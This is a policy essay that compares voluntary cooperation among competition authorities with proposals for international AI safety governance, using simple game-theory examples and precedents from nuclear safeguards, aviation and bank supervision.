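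A recommendation can end the waiting by changing what the agencies expect of each other. If A thinks B will switch with probability p, A's expected gain from switching is 3p − (1 − p), or 4p − 1, which is positive when p is above 25%. A recommendation that B has publicly endorsed could easily make A that confident. Nobody then has to police the agreement, because an agency that left it would lose money.

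The agencies might instead argue about whose existing form to use. If they choose A's, A gains €4 million because it has nothing to change, and B gains €3 million. If they choose B's, the gains are reversed. Each prefers its own form but would still rather use the other's than have no common form, so both outcomes are equilibria.

### Deciding a merger

Now suppose two companies in A want to merge. They would earn €10 million more, and customers in B would lose €6 million through higher prices. Both agencies must approve the merger. A's law gives no grounds for blocking it, so if A's agency blocked it, the agency would waste €1 million defending the decision in court.

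| | B approves | B prohibits |
|---|---|---|
| A approves | 10, −6 | 0, 0 |
| A prohibits | −1, 0 | −1, 0 |

A does better by approving, whatever B does. B then loses €6 million if it approves and nothing if it prohibits. In the only equilibrium, therefore, A approves and B prohibits. A recommendation to decide alike would not change this, because either B would have to accept the harm or A would have to prohibit a merger that its own law allows.

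B's prohibition also costs the two countries a combined gain of €4 million. Bradford's *Antitrust Law in Global Markets* (2012) explains that this can happen because American and EU antitrust law both aim to protect domestic consumers. An authority may therefore block a merger whose benefits abroad exceed the harm in its own market. But if customers in B stood to lose €15 million, the same prohibition would prevent a loss larger than the gain abroad.

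If A could pay B €8 million to approve the merger, each country would be €2 million better off. Competition agencies cannot make such payments, but they can accept remedies. Suppose the companies could protect customers in B by selling a factory, at a cost of €3 million. A would still gain €7 million, and B could approve the merger without harm. Boeing and Microsoft both won approval by making broadly similar concessions. Remedies cannot make a merger acceptable if it is profitable only because it raises prices.

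Authorities sometimes reach conflicting decisions for reasons other than conflicting interests. In the General Electric case, they treated the markets as global and disagreed mainly about what the merged company would do. Writing alongside Tritell in 2005, the antitrust lawyer Charles Stark distinguished between agreement on goals, on methods of analysis and on the results of cases. He thought the United States and the EU had largely agreed on protecting consumers and had come much closer in their analysis, but had a mixed record of reaching the same results. The European Commission dropped its objections to Oracle's purchase of PeopleSoft after an American court ruled for Oracle, but American and European courts applied opposite principles to British Airways' loyalty payments to travel agents.

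The choice of a common rule also matters more for decisions than for procedures. Two adequate filing forms may work almost equally well. Tritell points out that agencies could easily agree to block every merger that gives a company more than half the market, but that this would be a bad rule.

### What scholars expect of agency networks

Anne-Marie Slaughter, an American legal scholar and the best-known advocate of networks of officials, once wrote that such cooperation was becoming "the most widespread and effective mode of international governance". *A New World Order* (Slaughter, 2004) explains how it could work without any power to command. Officials in a network can only inform and persuade each other, but once persuaded, they can use their legal powers at home. They also help design the solutions they later have to apply. Slaughter expects some "informed divergence" too, where an agency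 keeps its own rule after learning why others chose differently, as Israel did with its market-share threshold. She acknowledges that the evidence consists of clusters of examples.

Kal Raustiala, another American legal scholar, studied networks of securities, antitrust and environmental regulators. As Slaughter reports, Raustiala found that these networks help stronger states export their rules to weaker ones, partly through network effects, which make a rule more useful as more countries adopt it. For example, suppose switching to a common form costs an agency €1 million and saves it €400,000 for each partner that also uses the form. The agency gains by switching once three partners have done so. Raustiala expects the most convergence where one regulator dominates. In antitrust, the United States had a strong competitor in the EU, and countries formed clusters, with Mexico moving towards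 the American model and eastern Europe towards the EU's.

Scholars who study conflicts between states disagree about why binding rules failed. Andrew Guzman believed countries would set antitrust rules to suit their trade. Exporting countries would be too lenient because foreigners paid the higher prices, and importing ones would be too strict because foreign producers bore the cost. He wanted countries to negotiate universal standards in the WTO, where a country that lost from an antitrust deal could receive compensation in another area.

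Bradford (2007), in *International Antitrust Negotiations and the False Hope of the WTO*, replies that this makes antitrust look too much like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by breaking an agreement even though both would be better off keeping it. In Bradford's view, governments sometimes failed to agree because they expected an agreement to do them more harm than good. At other times they wanted common rules but disagreed about which ones, and could not predict who would gain from them. Each government then had reason to misstate its likely losses, and nobody knew who should compensate whom. Bradford thinks that once states had agreed on common rules, they would largely comply without outside enforcement, so the WTO's dispute settlement system would add little.

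Pierre-Hugues Verdier is more sceptical about informal networks. In *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2009), a summary of his research, he argues that regulators answer to politicians and interest groups at home and generally cannot trade concessions in one field for gains in another. They therefore settle their differences by weakening a standard or letting powerful states impose theirs. Verdier found that the ICN had been relatively successful with merger procedures, where members' interests converged. The Basel Committee, a network of bank supervisors, at first succeeded in raising the capital that banks hold against losses. But banks gradually won looser treatment from their national supervisors, and the committee could do little to stop it.

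*Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), a reply on the same website, Opinio Juris, argues that critics should compare networks with treaties, which states also break. It adds that coordination is valuable in itself, since both parties to a contract sign it expecting to benefit.

*Coordination and Conflict* (Ahdieh 2015) argues that Verdier gives up on networks too early. Countries that disagree about which standard to adopt may still prefer any common standard to none, like the agencies arguing over whose form to use. A network can help them by showing which standard the others are moving toward. Ahdieh's example is the US securities regulator, which resisted international accounting standards for years but gradually accepted them as they seemed likely to dominate. This argument works for filing forms but not for the merger above, where B prefers a conflicting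 decision to approval.

*Rethinking International Cooperation* (2011) argues that theories based on rational, self-interested states struggle to explain why networks such as the ICN emerged and how they affect states' behaviour. If working together changes officials' views of what their country needs, the payoffs in a game-theory model can change too.

Even an effective network may lack the authority to make certain choices. *The Law and Politics of Global Competition*, by Townley, Guidi and Tavares, examines the ICN's influence and legitimacy. In *Accountability in Global Governance Through Transnational Networks*, Slaughter (2004) reports a common complaint that unelected officials treat political trade-offs as technical questions. Few voters would mind if officials chose a filing form, but voters have a stronger claim to be consulted when officials decide whether one country's consumers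 should pay for another country's profits.

### What evidence could settle the dispute

If Slaughter is right that persuasion matters most, agencies would often adopt recommendations that bring losses at home, and keep them after a change of government. If Verdier is right that domestic pressure matters most, adoption would fall as those losses grew, and agencies would later relax rules that hurt local companies. Researchers could test this by estimating what each country would lose from each ICN practice, such as fees, before checking who adopted it. The practice on local nexus can reduce an agency's fee income, and in 2011 fewer countries met it than met the practice on early filing. This fits Verdier's view, but rules on nexus are also harder to write and check.

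Researchers could test Guzman's theory by checking whether countries become stricter in industries where they import more. Bradford offers a simpler test of bias in the EU. Between 1995 and 2005, a quarter of the mergers notified to the European Commission involved an American company, but only 12% of those it prohibited did. That is evidence against a general bias, although the 12% seems to represent just two mergers. The American mergers may also have been unusually harmless, so a better test would compare cases with similar market shares.

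Ahdieh's view would gain support if countries that argued against a common standard and lost still followed it years later without compensation. If they returned to their own standards when domestic companies complained, Verdier would have the better explanation.

### When voluntary convergence works

Merger procedures suited a voluntary network because its members shared the gains, and Verdier found that networks succeed most in such cases. The merging companies also wanted convergence, though Bradford considers the cost of filing under many different laws small relative to the value of a typical deal. Banks had the opposite incentive under the Basel rules because they could profit if their own supervisor was more lenient.

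The officials also had enough expertise and independence to agree on practical rules. Lucey calls them an "epistemic community", a group of experts with a shared way of thinking about their field, and considers this a good environment for non-binding rules. Independence varies more. Lucey cites Fox and Trebilcock, who studied nine jurisdictions and found that political interference ranged from rare to pervasive.

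Regular contact helped agencies learn what to expect from each other. Ahdieh notes that repeated dealings also discourage cheating, because a partner can retaliate next time. Giorgio Monti (2022), in *Designing a Cooperation Framework for Regulating Competition in Digital Markets*, argues that trust built in merger cases can carry over to discussions of other competition problems. But these meetings need funding, and five officials of the US Federal Trade Commission, writing for PYMNTS, mention the support of successive agency heads and a major commitment of resources.

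Finally, a partner that ignored a recommendation usually did limited damage. Bradford points out that if one country tolerates a cartel of its exporters, the importing country can prosecute the cartel under its own law. This option protects countries with strong authorities much better than those that cannot obtain the evidence or enforce a fine.

### Which AI tasks are coordination problems

Common scoring rules are the closest AI counterpart to a filing form. If two institutes count attempts and grade answers the same way, each can use the other's results, and neither gains by changing its method alone. They may still disagree about which standard to use, since each may prefer the software it already has. Agreement becomes harder if a scoring rule makes one country's models look safer or more capable, because governments might then care more about their developers' rankings than about comparable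 scores.

Pooling secret test questions gives each institute a reason to contribute too little. Suppose two institutes can each contribute a set of questions at a cost of €3 million, including the risk of a leak, and every set in the pool is worth €2 million to each institute. If both contribute, each gains €1 million. But either could save €3 million by contributing nothing, and would lose only €2 million in value. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so neither contributes, although both would be better off if they did.

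The institutes could solve this problem by giving access only to contributors. An institute that contributed nothing would then gain nothing, so it would want to contribute if it expected the other to. Repeated exchanges could also work. An institute that cheats gains €2 million once, while one that contributes gains €1 million in every round. If both stop sharing after any cheating, contributing pays as long as each round has at least a 50% chance of being followed by another. But one member could still ruin the pool by leaking the questions to a developer, so institutes that pool questions lack the easy protection against a bad partner that competition authorities had.

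Whether institutes would warn each other early about a dangerous capability depends on how their governments see the risk. Suppose a warning from country A would save country B €10 million but cost A €2 million, because the developer might object or the details might leak. If the danger affects only B, A has no immediate reason to warn it and would do so mainly in the hope of a warning in return. If an attack on B would also cost A €5 million, warning B is in A's own interest. But if A sees B as a rival that might exploit the weakness, the cost of the warning could exceed any benefit.

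When a country decides whether to restrict a home developer's model, its interests usually conflict with those of other countries. Suppose a model earns its home country, A, €10 billion, while attacks that use it cost A €2 billion and country B €12 billion. Country A gains €8 billion by leaving the model on sale, even though the two countries together lose €4 billion. Country B could veto a merger, but if it banned the model, attackers in country A could still use it against B. A recommendation to restrict the model would not give country A a reason to do so.

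Better safeguards may be easier to agree on, for the same reason that remedies help with mergers. If a new filter prevented the attacks and cost the developer €1 billion, A would gain €9 billion and should require it without any pressure from B. If the filter cost €3 billion, A would gain only €7 billion and would rather leave the model as it was.

### When both countries fear a catastrophe

Countries with opposing commercial interests can agree to restrict a model if it is dangerous enough. Suppose A's model still earns it €10 billion, but could cause a catastrophe that would cost each country €1,000 billion. Leaving smaller harms aside, A would expect to lose more than it gained from the model if the chance of catastrophe were above 1%. B earns nothing from the model and would want it restricted however small the risk. The two governments would therefore agree only if the chance were above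 1%.

They may also disagree because they estimate the risk differently. If A puts it at 0.5% and B at 2%, their dispute looks like a conflict over money, but A would change its position if good evidence persuaded it that B was right. AI institutes can help most here by testing the model together and sharing the logs. Each government still has a reason to mislead the other, since A wants to protect its developer and B wants the restriction, so neither will accept the other's estimate without evidence.

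The problem changes again if B has a similar model. Suppose both governments agree on a 2% chance of catastrophe if either model goes on sale, and releasing the second model adds no risk. The expected loss is €20 billion for each country, and a country that releases its own model earns €10 billion. The table gives the results in billions of euros, with A's result first.

| | B holds back | B releases |
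|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −20, −10 |
| A releases | −10, −20 | −10, −10 |

As with the filing form, there are two equilibria. If both countries hold back their models, neither wants to release. If both have released, neither gains by withdrawing alone, because the danger would remain. A recommendation could help them choose restraint, but A should hold back only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same. For a competition agency deciding whether to switch forms, the threshold was 25%. If A holds back and B releases, A ends up €10 billion worse off than if it had released too, while an agency that switches forms alone loses €1 million.

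Each government would therefore want to check that the other had held back. They would need less assurance if they thought a catastrophe was more likely. At a 10% chance of catastrophe, A should hold back if it thinks B is more than 10% likely to do so. If each model instead added its own separate risk, A should hold back whenever its own model's risk exceeded 1%, even if B did not hold back.

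## Absent countries and rival models of cooperation

Most of the companies that could soon build a catastrophically dangerous model are American or Chinese. The United States belongs to both the ICN and the AI network but opposes binding international rules on AI. China belongs to neither network, so the networks' members have to deal with it in other forums.

### China and the ICN

China's competition authority, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), appears never to have joined the ICN, although it enforces a competition law and would qualify. A senior Chinese official said in May 2019 that China was considering membership, according to MLex's *China 'actively considering' joining ICN, other global due-process frameworks* (2019). American and European officials also tried to persuade SAMR to join the ICN's new framework on fair procedures, but it declined. Two practitioners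 interviewed for Reorg's *Urgent need to strengthen international competition rules, SAMR official says* guessed that the obstacle was Taiwan's membership of the ICN. Taiwan's authority could join without anyone settling Taiwan's status because ICN members are agencies, not states. If the practitioners are right, this rule has also helped keep SAMR out.

The Hong Kong Competition Commission joined in December 2013, but it applies Hong Kong's own law and reviews mergers only in telecommunications.

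Other authorities mostly deal with SAMR, China's market regulator, one at a time. In September 2025, China Daily quoted an official as saying that China had cooperation agreements with 37 jurisdictions and competition chapters in 19 trade deals. The American agencies signed a memorandum with SAMR's predecessors in 2011 and agreed on guidance for merger cases later that year. SAMR officials also attend competition meetings at UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. In 2021 China hosted the competition conference of the BRICS countries (then Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa), where officials signed memoranda online (Zhong, *The 7th BRICS International Competition Conference was Successfully Held in China*).

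China's absence has probably harmed the ICN less than one might expect. The drafters of China's competition law adopted many of the ICN's recommendations anyway, and membership would not have obliged SAMR to follow the rest. It is also unclear whether membership would have prevented the delays that ended Qualcomm's bid for NXP, since ICN members also reach conflicting decisions. The main loss is contact, since SAMR officials don't help write the standards and their foreign counterparts have fewer chances to get to know them before a difficult case.

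### China's other partners on AI

China signed the declaration at Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, but it was not among the countries that launched the AI network six months later. In February 2025 a group of Chinese research institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the AI institutes abroad. That July, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai. At the same conference a year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

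If Chinese experts teach those partners how to test models, while the AI network's members follow guidance based largely on an American draft, two sets of methods could develop. In antitrust, countries similarly clustered around American and European law.

Members of the AI network can still test Chinese models with published weights, but only after release. They can't learn what went wrong inside a Chinese laboratory unless the developer or the Chinese government tells them.

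### The US–China talks

During President Trump's visit to China in May 2026, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). Before the talks began, the consultant Paul Triolo expected them to cover basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was open to discussing shared risks, according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*. On 20 September, Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. They mainly discussed trade, but their teams also discussed AI (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)).

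Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington later that week and agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described the summit as producing no major breakthroughs. The White House said the leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence".

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also warned that their interests and approaches would not always converge (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). At a summit in Shenzhen the following week, Trump and Xi agreed that no major military operation should start unless a human is involved. The US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips that week, but Bessent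 said competition would not affect the military agreement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

It is unclear which incidents are serious enough for an alert, or how soon one government must tell the other. If a test like the British one in July counted, the American government might have to tell China how well an American model attacks real systems. Both governments therefore have a reason to define incidents narrowly.

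The ICN's founders kept trade out of their network, while the US–China talks on AI run alongside negotiations over tariffs. This arrangement lets the two governments exchange a concession on AI for one on another issue, which agencies in a network usually cannot do, but it also puts the AI talks at risk whenever trade relations worsen. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the future of their tariff truce is also at stake.

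### What the US government will accept

In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had already told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI.

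The US government still accepts some cooperation. It belongs to the AI network, exchanges alerts with China and accepts a limit on military use, but none of these commitments gives an international body power over an American developer. American officials took a similar position on antitrust. In the 1990s they doubted the case for WTO rules, and they then helped to found the ICN.

The United States also continues to take part in the ICN. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, gave a speech in favour of deregulation at its 2025 conference in Edinburgh (Ferguson (2025), in *Competition in the 21st Century*). According to MLex (2026), he is now also a vice chair of Trump's "Super Intelligence Force", which coordinates the federal response to AI risks.

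The heads of the leading American laboratories want more regulation than their government does. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that within five weeks Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had all published proposals for regulating frontier AI. They may welcome common rules partly because the rules would also bind their competitors.

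### A few developers in two countries

About a hundred agencies of very different strength can take part in merger review because each has some power over companies that sell in its country. If the American agencies left the ICN, the other members could still review American mergers.

If the American institute left the AI network and the US government kept unreleased models in the country, most members would have very few frontier models to test before release. Axios noted that by mid-July 2026 the US government had already intervened twice to restrict or delay access to frontier models.

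Relying on a few developers also means one fault can affect many countries. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, warned G20 finance ministers that financial institutions now depend on the same few models and cloud providers. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), written with Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, cites this warning in support of common rules.

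One advantage of concentration is that an agreement between two governments could cover most frontier models, whereas no two competition authorities could settle how the world reviews mergers. But an agreement between the United States and China might serve their own developers and security first, and it would cover less of the frontier if companies elsewhere caught up.

### What countries without a frontier developer can do

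Researchers in these countries know their own languages and institutions better than a distant evaluator does. *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) gives the example of a researcher in Nairobi who notices a risk in local languages or public services that an evaluator in Silicon Valley misses. The network's multilingual exercises support this, since native speakers caught harmful answers that a judge model had accepted. An institute in a country without a frontier developer also has less reason to make any company's model look safe. It could repeat other institutes' tests on open-weight models or contribute secret test questions.

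In return, such a country could ask for prompt warnings about dangers to its infrastructure, short summaries of results before release, and supervised access to models. It may also need money. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora, who led discussions on safe AI at a UN meeting of 170 countries in July 2026, want a trust fund like the one that supports the UN's climate panel. They also propose that a few countries try out AI systems under joint supervision, as financial regulators do with new products.

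A country acting alone has little leverage over developers. Suppose a testing requirement would cost a developer 5% of its worldwide revenue, mainly through delays, and ten countries each provide 3% of that revenue. If only one of them required the tests, the developer would rather leave that country than comply. It would comply if all ten did, because leaving them all would cost it 30%. But the developer could break up the group by offering one member early access in return for an exemption, and its home government could threaten all ten with tariffs. The ten could reduce the risk of a separate deal by publishing their requirement together and promising not to negotiate exemptions.

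Governments can also set conditions for their own use of AI. For example, a health ministry could refuse to buy a model that has not been independently evaluated. This would not stop criminals from using the model, but it would give the developer a commercial reason to allow an evaluation.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026, leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published a joint appeal initiated by Finland and Norway. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists Germany, Spain, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates among the first signatories, along with five of the AI network's ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore.

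The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). By mid-October more than 30 countries had signed, according to Komaitis.

The signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols with mandatory testing before deployment, and independent evaluators to have enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise. They did not define a frontier model or say which dangers the tests should cover.

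Their most ambitious proposal is for UN members to explore a new international institution that would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. Of these tasks, the ICN only sets standards. Verification would require developers or governments to open their models, records or data centres to outsiders. Thresholds would require agreement on how to measure a capability, so the AI network's work on comparable tests would be useful even to governments that want a much stronger body.

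The UN held a special summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026) reported that Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, thought the summit had heeded the appeal. The main message the Finnish ministry took from it was much more general: AI should be human-centred and well governed, and countries should share its benefits more evenly. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during the country's coming G20 presidency. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026 (Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*). In early December 2026 governments still had no general agreement.

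### The case for an internet-style network

Komaitis supports the appeal's demands for testing and access but doubts that a new central institution is the right way to meet them. No single body runs the internet. The Internet Engineering Task Force writes technical standards, regional registries distribute addresses, and the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers coordinates domain names.

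Computer security teams developed in a similar way. In 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disrupted much of the early internet. The response was badly coordinated, so American officials backed a new centre for such emergencies. Companies, universities and governments set up their own response teams, and in 1990 some of them founded a forum to share information. The American-backed centre did not become a world authority. Komaitis wants AI institutes to develop the same way, with common standards, secure ways to share evidence, accreditation for institutes that can protect sensitive models, and controlled access to those models.

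AI is far more concentrated, a weakness in the comparison that Komaitis partly acknowledges. Universities could study the Morris worm because it had infected their own computers. An institute in Nairobi, however skilled its staff, cannot study an unreleased model on a server in California without permission. Accreditation would show that the institute deserved access, but somebody would still have to make the developer provide it.

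A distributed network also offers no obvious way for the United States or China to check that the other has held back a dangerous model, so supporters of an international institution have a stronger case on that point. Komaitis is more persuasive about expertise, because even a powerful institution would need skilled evaluators in many countries, and governments can start training them now.

### Nuclear safeguards, aviation and bank supervision

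Governments have built other forms of cooperation that require more of states than the ICN does. The United States and China both take part in the other three in this table.

| Model | What it needs from states | What it has delivered | A known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICN | A competition authority that chooses to join | Merger procedures that many countries partly share | Members still reach conflicting decisions on major mergers |
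| Nuclear safeguards | A binding duty to declare nuclear material and admit inspectors | Safeguards in more than 180 countries; evidence in 1992 that North Korea had under-reported its plutonium | Iraq hid a weapons programme until 1991 while inspectors visited its declared sites |
| Aviation certificates | Common minimum standards, capable regulators and trust between them | Aircraft that can fly abroad without a new certificate for each country | Many regulators relied on American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people |
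| Bank supervision | Supervisors who agree on standards, governments that adopt them, and openness to peer review | Common capital rules since 1988, and stricter ones after the 2008 crisis | Banks that met the capital rules still needed rescue in 2007–09 |

**Nuclear safeguards.** The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons. A government declares its material, and inspectors count it, seal containers, install cameras and take samples. The agency's board can report a violation to the UN Security Council. In 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI wrote that the most capable AI projects would eventually need a similar agency. Supporters point out that training a frontier model takes a large data centre, which is hard to hide.

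Suppose inspectors visit ten of a country's 100 large data centres each month, chosen at random, and would recognise a forbidden training run. A six-month run at one site would have a 0.9⁶, or about 53%, chance of escaping them. If they visited 20 a month, the chance would fall to 26%. These figures are of little use if the government has not declared the site, which was the problem in Iraq. The IAEA later drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but countries can choose whether to accept it.

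Critics object that uranium is scarce and physical, whereas anyone who steals a model's weights can copy them. The main nuclear treaty also lets five countries keep their weapons without obliging them to accept inspections, and two of the five, the United States and China, are the countries AI inspectors would mainly need access to. The 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up medium-range missiles is a closer precedent, because each admitted the other's inspectors. It lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating.

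**Aviation certificates.** Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries accept each other's airworthiness certificates if these meet common minimum standards. Separate agreements let a regulator approve a foreign aircraft design without repeating every test. Japan could similarly accept a British AI evaluation, sparing developers repeated tests. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a tougher version in 2023, in which an international organisation would certify countries whose AI regulation met common standards. Certified countries would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries.

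Few countries could bear the consequences of carrying out that threat if the United States declined to take part. Another objection is that an aircraft design stays much the same for years, while a developer can change an AI model in an afternoon. The 737 MAX also shows how one regulator's mistake can spread to many others. Recognition still left them free to reverse their decisions, and China and the EU grounded the aircraft before the American regulator did.

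**Bank supervision.** The Basel Committee is the closest of the three to the ICN because its members are mostly agencies and its standards are not binding. China joined in 2009, so Chinese officials do take part in informal networks of regulators. Unlike the ICN, the committee sends teams from other members to check whether national rules match its standards, then publishes a grade. In 2014 it rated the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant".

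In 2023 the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman proposed a board of national regulators for AI, modelled on the Financial Stability Board. Expert regulators on such a board could revise standards without negotiating a new treaty. But most AI institutes, unlike bank supervisors, cannot impose the standards they agree on.

Even a well-run committee can leave an important risk out of its standards. In June 2007 Britain's regulator let the mortgage lender Northern Rock use the Basel rules' more advanced method for calculating its capital needs. The bank looked so well capitalised that it announced a higher dividend, but it depended on short-term borrowing, for which the Basel Committee had no common standard. Customers were queuing to withdraw their savings by September. The committee wrote such a standard after the crisis, but it has struggled to keep governments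 to a timetable. The EU, Britain and the United States all missed the January 2023 start date for its last major package of reforms, agreed in 2017.
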